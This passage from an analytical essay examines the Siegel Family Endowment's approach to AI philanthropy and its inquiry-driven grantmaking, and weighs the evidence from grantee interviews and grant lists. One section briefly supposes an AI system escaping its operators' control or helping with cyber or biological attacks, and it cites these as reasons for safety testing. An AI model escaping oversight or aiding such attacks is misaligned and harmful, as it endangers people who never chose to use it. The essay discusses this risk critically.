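Finally, Knight criticizes philanthropy's "ad hoc" approach. She says foundations call AI transformational, then treat it as a temporary initiative or a separate portfolio. Humanity AI is itself a five-year initiative devoted to AI, so the same criticism partly applies to her foundation. Elder answers that AI is part of all of Siegel's work on education, jobs and infrastructure. He belongs to four to six groups of AI funders and says many of them rush to spend money before agreeing on a purpose. He considers Humanity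 AI an exception because its members share the goal of giving communities a say over AI. But its five areas, which include democracy and security, are so broad that almost any grant about AI could serve that goal.

### Whether AI is a different kind of technology

Knight's case against a separate field depends on AI being enough like earlier technologies, and many people who work on AI safety would dispute that it is. Programmers wrote the rules that older software followed, but developers train AI systems and often discover their abilities afterwards. These systems also increasingly act on their own. If one escaped its operators' control, or helped someone carry out a major cyberattack or biological attack, it could harm people who had never chosen to use it. Preventing that takes specialists who can test the most capable models, and institutions with the authority to act on the results.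 Asking a community what it needs would do little to help.

Knight doesn't discuss either danger in her July 2024 and December 2025 essays or in the Bridgespan interview. She comes closest in the 2024 essay, where she asks builders to be mindful of unintended harm. Humanity AI has a security programme, but the examples in its launch announcement are driverless cars and automated lending. Knight may have discussed the subject elsewhere, perhaps in March 2026, when she was a guest in an episode on philanthropy of Cathy O'Neil's podcast *AI Skeptics* (mathbabe, 2026).

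ImpactAlpha suggested in February that investors' worries about "X-risk", the possibility that AI could destroy humanity, were giving way to ordinary questions of governance. This was the site's view, not Knight's, and events soon complicated it. ImpactAlpha's *Shaping the Algorithm* section later featured Anthropic's decision to limit the release of its Mythos model. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) found a real jump in AI's ability to exploit software flaws. A model like that could solve a problem for a hospital's security team and still be dangerous in other hands, so a funder has to consider its risks as well as its benefits.

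Knight could reply that other funders already cover these risks. Freedman Consulting distinguishes foundations that use AI to address social problems from those concerned with global catastrophe, which fund safety research and train specialists. A foundation that spends $33 million a year has good reason to specialise. It could reasonably make no grants on catastrophic risk, but its explanation of what AI is should still cover that risk, because Knight tells every funder to get that explanation right first.

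In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (November 2026) take a different middle position from Knight's, between people who expect superintelligence to remake society and people who defend the status quo. Their argument is general and does not respond to Knight. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on the technology itself. That view supports Knight's emphasis on institutions. Unlike Knight in her essays, they also treat the automation of AI research as a serious prospect, without assuming that it would lead to superintelligence. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Knight's foundation could act on that, for example, by helping the libraries, schools and local networks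 it already supports to withstand cyberattacks.

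## Grantmaking organised around questions: the method and the evidence for it

Siegel Family Endowment tries to choose its grants through a method it calls inquiry-driven grantmaking. Staff and grantees agree on a question, use the grant to test possible answers, and let the findings shape the next question. The method resembles Knight's advice to work out what AI is before writing a strategy for it. *Better Questions, Better Insights*, a white paper the foundation published for other funders in May 2026, gives the fullest account.

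"We typically don't fund solutions to known problems," Knight writes in its opening letter. The foundation would rather investigate which problems are worth solving. She says the approach grew out of grants that had "failed", because staff wanted to keep what they had learned from them.

Her main example is young people who are cut off from work. A funder that asks how to raise their job placement rate will pay for training and résumé workshops, then count who still has a job after 90 days. Knight would ask what keeps these young people out and how to remove it. The funder would then work with employers on their hiring rules, and might count how many dropped credential requirements. Asking the wider question could reveal a barrier that no workshop would fix. But an employer can drop a requirement from its job adverts and go on hiring the same kinds of people, so the funder would still need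 to know who got jobs.

Knight is credited only with the letter. Stefaan Verhulst and Hannah Chafetz of The GovLab, a research group, wrote the first chapter, on an emerging "science of questions". Three members of Knight's staff wrote the rest. Laura Maher argues for the method and calls on other funders to adopt it, while Amanda Ahern and Kyla Kasharian explain how it works.

The GovLab chapter comes from a group that Siegel Family Endowment funds, so it is not an outside endorsement. The endowment's *Our Grantees* lists a $100,000 grant to GovLab for 2024–2025, and its *An Opening for Care* (2026) lists another $165,000 among payments for the first half of 2026.

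### Six stages of a grant

Maher says that staff in philanthropy usually identify a problem, select a solution and measure outcomes they chose in advance. Ahern and Kasharian divide a grant's life into six stages and change something at each. They acknowledge that other funders already use parts of the method, so the middle column below is a simplification.

| Stage | Typical funder | Siegel's method |
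|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Staff choose problems and programmes | Staff start with a broad question, look for gaps in knowledge and collect questions from grantees and peers |
| Sourcing | Applicants present their record and a project | Staff ask organisations what puzzles them and what funders are missing |
| Proposal | The applicant writes and the funder decides | Staff and applicant write together, stating a hypothesis and the evidence they will collect |
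| Engagement | Grantees report progress against targets | Short written updates twice a year lead into conversations about what both sides are learning |
| Synthesis | Staff review each grant separately | Staff compare findings across grants and revise their questions |
| Sharing | The funder publicises successes | Staff take findings to the people who can use them, including grantees and other funders |

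The most important change comes at the proposal stage, when staff tell grantees that renewal depends on the quality of the lessons from the project and whether they still bear on the foundation's questions, rather than on the usual measures, such as the number of people served. Suppose a tutoring charity planned to reach 500 children, reached 300, and found out why the other families stayed away. It could win a renewal. A charity that reached 800 children but learned nothing new might not.

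A good reason to organise grants around questions is that when a funder judges a training programme by its placement rate, the managers can raise the rate by admitting people who would have found work anyway. But the number of people served is a rough check that the money reached someone, and an outsider can verify it. The foundation largely decides for itself whether the learning was good enough or is still relevant. Ahern and Kasharian borrow Verhulst's criteria for a good question, which include feasibility and the involvement of the people affected, but they don't say how much learning is enough for a grant to be renewed.

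Accounts of Siegel's method also differ on who asks the first question. Maher writes that Siegel begins by asking community partners which questions worry them most. Ahern and Kasharian write that strategy begins with a broad question from staff, and that grantees and other organisations add theirs later. The order matters because the first question limits the ones that follow. Verhulst and Chafetz describe a more open process at The GovLab, in which experts and people with direct experience draft questions and the public votes on which to prioritise.

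According to Siegel Family Endowment's *What We Fund*, a decision usually comes about a year after the first conversation, and most proposals go through several rounds of development. Writing the proposal with the funder spares applicants from guessing what it wants, but a small charity may not be able to wait a year.

### The AI example

A table after the first chapter pairs "narrow" questions with broader ones. The narrow question about AI is "How can we ensure AI is used ethically?" A funder who starts with that question might support ethical principles, training for developers, review boards or audits for bias.

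The broader version of the question is who gets to define "ethical AI", whose values go into the systems, and which power relations the systems "reinforce or disrupt". A funder who starts with that question might help gig workers, or tenants whom landlords screen by algorithm, to organise and set their own demands. The table's other suggestions are designing systems with their users, investigating how AI concentrates power, and campaigning for public ownership of basic AI infrastructure.

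In a city where landlords use software to score tenants, a foundation asking the narrow question might pay auditors to check whether the software rejects Black applicants more often than white applicants with the same payment history. A foundation asking the broader question might fund a tenants' association, whose members could demand that audit, a right of appeal or an end to scoring. The association may raise options an auditor would never consider. But tenants who win a fairness rule still need someone to check that landlords follow it, so the second grant can't replace the first. Siegel Family Endowment accepts that both approaches have value.

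The wording of the broader question is fairly open, since AI might either reinforce existing power or disrupt it, but the suggested grants are much less open. Investigators who aim to "expose how AI concentrates power" already believe that it does, and campaigners for public ownership have already decided who should own the infrastructure. A foundation may reasonably fund campaigns for causes it believes in, but it shouldn't describe them as inquiry.

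A better test would be a question with more than one plausible answer. For example, the foundation could ask whether tenants do better when they help write the rules for screening software or when an independent auditor enforces standard rules. It would have to fund both approaches and be willing to conclude that the auditor helped tenants more.

### Modern Classrooms and the rural grantees

Maher's clearest example from the foundation's own grants is Modern Classrooms Project, a nonprofit that trains teachers. The shared question was how the nonprofit could study and document its model of teacher leadership to train more educators and influence similar organisations.

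At first, the funder and the grantee thought of growth as spreading the model and adding credentialed teachers. During the grant, they came to think that growth lasts when teacher leaders in a region support each other and adapt the model to local schools. They shifted their strategy to building regional networks, a change that an ordinary funder with a fixed target might have resisted.

The change may well have been wise, but Maher doesn't say what evidence prompted it. She gives no figures for how many teachers trained, how many kept using the model or what their students learned. People often change their definition of success after learning something important during a project, but they also do it when they are about to miss a target. Without the original plan and results, a reader can't tell which happened here.

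The second case concerns rural organisations. Maher reports that participants were positive about generative AI and eager to find uses for it in their communities, although staff had expected scepticism and slow adoption. Participants also thought that small local organisations, with their close social ties, were better placed to innovate with AI than larger ones. This is a good example of the method working at a basic level, because staff asked a question and reported an answer they hadn't expected.

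Siegel Family Endowment's *Rural Innovation Is Happening. Why Don't We Hear More About It?* describes three sessions the foundation held with 18 grantees and specialists between April and September 2025. The participants included academics and policy researchers as well as people running local projects, so their views don't represent those of rural residents in general. Grantees also have some reason to sound enthusiastic about technology when a technology funder asks them about it.

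Siegel Family Endowment's separate account of the AI session, *Shaping AI on Rural Terms*, is much more cautious than Maher's. Participants called poor or expensive broadband the biggest barrier. Colby Hall of Craft Philanthropy feared a repeat of earlier coding drives, "training people to death without getting them a job". Amanda Weinstein of the Center on Rural Innovation asked who would receive the gains from higher productivity, since they usually go to business owners. Maher's summary includes none of these warnings, though she may be describing a different session.

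Some participants then planned to document rural AI success stories and present them at education conferences. That could correct a bias among urban funders. It would also leave out the places where AI failed, even though Ahern and Kasharian urge foundations to publish failures and treat them as equally valuable. The white paper doesn't describe any failed Siegel grant in detail.

Maher's chapter also retells the origins of Post-it Notes, Southwest Airlines and Grameen Bank as stories about someone asking a better question. These stories show that a new question can help, but not how often it does, because the chapter leaves out people who asked an unusual question and went out of business. Its examples also include Siegel's own 2022 paper on schools, which the foundation credits with leading to new funding such as the Learning Landscapes Challenge, a contest backed by Siegel and one other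 foundation.

### What nine grantees said

Nine confidential interviews with grantee organisations during 2025 provide the best outside view of the method. Siegel Family Endowment's *You spoke, we listened* reports the results, including criticism, and the foundation's responses.

Grantees liked learning alongside the foundation. They praised joint proposals, shared questions and staff who attended conferences with them. Several said Siegel had supported them when they changed strategy, which they found rare among funders. One said that starting with questions lets a funder "own the fact that they might not be asking the right question". Most of the nine grantees encouraged the foundation to share its approach more widely, and it said the white paper was partly a response to that.

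Grantees complained mainly about unclear processes. They weren't always sure what to submit, when decisions would come or which member of staff to ask. One called dealing with Siegel reasonable but "somewhat ambiguous". Some described a more serious problem with foundations in general, in which a friendly programme officer says the work is going well but senior staff or the board disagree, which at worst puts the grant at risk.

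The foundation promised to refuse unsuitable applicants earlier, give clear timelines and explain which reports are required and which are optional. It had already promised earlier refusals a year before, and says the change took time to put into practice. It also added a section to its website on what it funds and how.

These changes should help with the paperwork, but they do less about the uncertainty the method itself creates. Siegel Family Endowment admits that a grant can produce "great learnings" and still no longer fit the foundation's questions as they change. A grantee could therefore do everything it agreed to and lose its funding because the funder's interests changed. The foundation responds by being open about its reasons, which is fair but doesn't make up for the lost funding.

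Siegel Family Endowment no longer gives each grant its own question. Several grantees now explore a shared question from different angles, each with its own hypothesis. This makes their findings easier to compare, but it probably gives each grantee less say over the question.

The interviews have serious limits as evidence, most of which Siegel Family Endowment discloses in its *Methodology* (2026). Its staff chose the nine organisations, all of them grantees, so the sample leaves out applicants that Siegel turned down. Each interview about philanthropy lasted 15 to 30 minutes and followed another interview for a case study or Q&A about the grantee. Siegel staff weren't present, though, and the interviewer promised anonymity, which would have made criticism easier.

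The foundation commissioned the research and published the report. The foundation describes the interviewer, Rachel Burstein, as independent, but also thanks her in the white paper for research and authorship, so she helped write the case for the method as well as gathering evidence about it. This doesn't mean she softened the findings.

The evidence also lacks a comparison group. Grantees said Siegel was unlike most funders, but nobody asked similar grantees of other foundations the same questions. Such a comparison is possible. According to the Skillman Foundation's *Listening and learning*, Skillman has used the Center for Effective Philanthropy since 2003 to survey its grantees confidentially and compare the results with those of its peers. The 2024 edition of Siegel Family Endowment's *You spoke, we listened* drew on only seven confidential interviews, plus a survey that wasn't anonymous.

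All nine grantees surveyed said shared learning and processes improved outcomes. But even a much larger survey would mainly show whether grantees like the method. Finding out whether students learn more or workers earn more requires a different kind of study.

### The risks the foundation admits

Ahern and Kasharian acknowledge that one risk of the method is choosing a "weak" question, such as asking how to fix a problem before finding out what the problem is. To avoid this, they decide which of four types of question they need. For school absences, the question could be descriptive (who is missing school?), diagnostic (why are they missing it?), predictive (will it continue?) or prescriptive (what should be done?).

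Organising grants around questions is useful when nobody understands the problem. When a good solution already exists, more questions may only delay its use. Maher says the method should add to what works, not replace it, but a foundation that typically avoids known solutions still gives up the chance to fund them. The best argument for the method is that a finding can help many more people than a small foundation could serve directly. That is true only if others use the finding, so the foundation should record who changed a decision because of it.

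The method also takes staff time. The foundation offers separate guides for five roles, which Elder (2026) calls "neither perfect nor prescriptive", and suggests starting small. In the guide for senior leaders, Siegel Family Endowment (2026) asks them to name something they don't know in their next three speeches or board meetings. That takes almost no effort, but writing every proposal with the applicant takes far more, and Ahern and Kasharian don't estimate how much.

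Some nonprofits may not want to take part, so the authors suggest explaining the method from the first call. But an organisation that needs the money is unlikely to tell a funder that it isn't interested.

The hardest problem is the lack of standard measures. *Inquiry-Driven Grantmaking* (2026), Siegel Family Endowment's guide for evaluation staff, argues that grantees spend enormous time reporting numbers that rarely affect decisions. Bonita Robertson-Hardy of the Aspen Institute similarly said in the rural sessions that people might learn more from a coffee shop reopening on Main Street than from a spreadsheet. Anyone can count reopened shops, so her example supports choosing better measures more than doing without them.

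Ahern and Kasharian reply that the method's rigour lies in reflection, synthesis and revising questions. They would give boards the traditional figures along with an account of what staff learned. They also want proposals to state their assumptions and the evidence that would prove or disprove them, which is the most scientific part of the method. But scientists also rely on comparisons and on checks by people with no stake in the result. Staff and grantees who wrote a hypothesis together both have reasons to find that the grant was worthwhile.

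More research may come from the Questions Lab, an academic project to study questioning. Siegel Family Endowment's *Our Approach* reports that the lab launched with grants from Siegel and the John Templeton Foundation. If the lab evaluates inquiry-driven grantmaking, it will be assessing a method that one of its funders uses.

### Where the money goes

The method doesn't cover every grant. A footnote in the white paper describes some grantees as separate initiatives alongside the core strategy, and the foundation's grant list has categories such as "Ancillary" and "Chairman's Initiative", which includes Khan Academy's $3 million grant for 2024–2027. The list doesn't show which grants follow the method, so the method's share of the budget is unclear.

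Payments for the first half of 2026, including some scheduled as late as August, came to $35.1 million, more than the foundation's grants for all of 2024. Open Athena, one of the science projects Knight favours, accounted for $10 million.

Besides Pursuit and CSforALL, the lists show grants to other organisations where Knight has held board seats. In that period the foundation paid $125,000 to the Regional Plan Association and $15,000 to READ Alliance, as well as $1 million to Pursuit. It had earlier granted $15,000 to the Center for an Urban Future.

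In its $27.9 million round of November 2026, Siegel Family Endowment funded several organisations that work through research, policy or teaching. These included the Advanced Education Research and Development Fund, the education nonprofit Bellwether, Aspen Digital and the Biodesign Challenge, a student competition. All four were also on the payment list for the first half of the year, counting Aspen Digital's parent institute. The round also funded the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the technology arm of the American union federation, and Arizona State University's foundation, which were not on that list and may be new grantees.

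The union grant fits Joshua Elder's stated aim of bringing workers into decisions about the technologies changing their jobs. The announcement names these six recipients but omits the amount of each grant and the question it should help to answer. If the foundation published the questions now, outsiders could later check what it learned.
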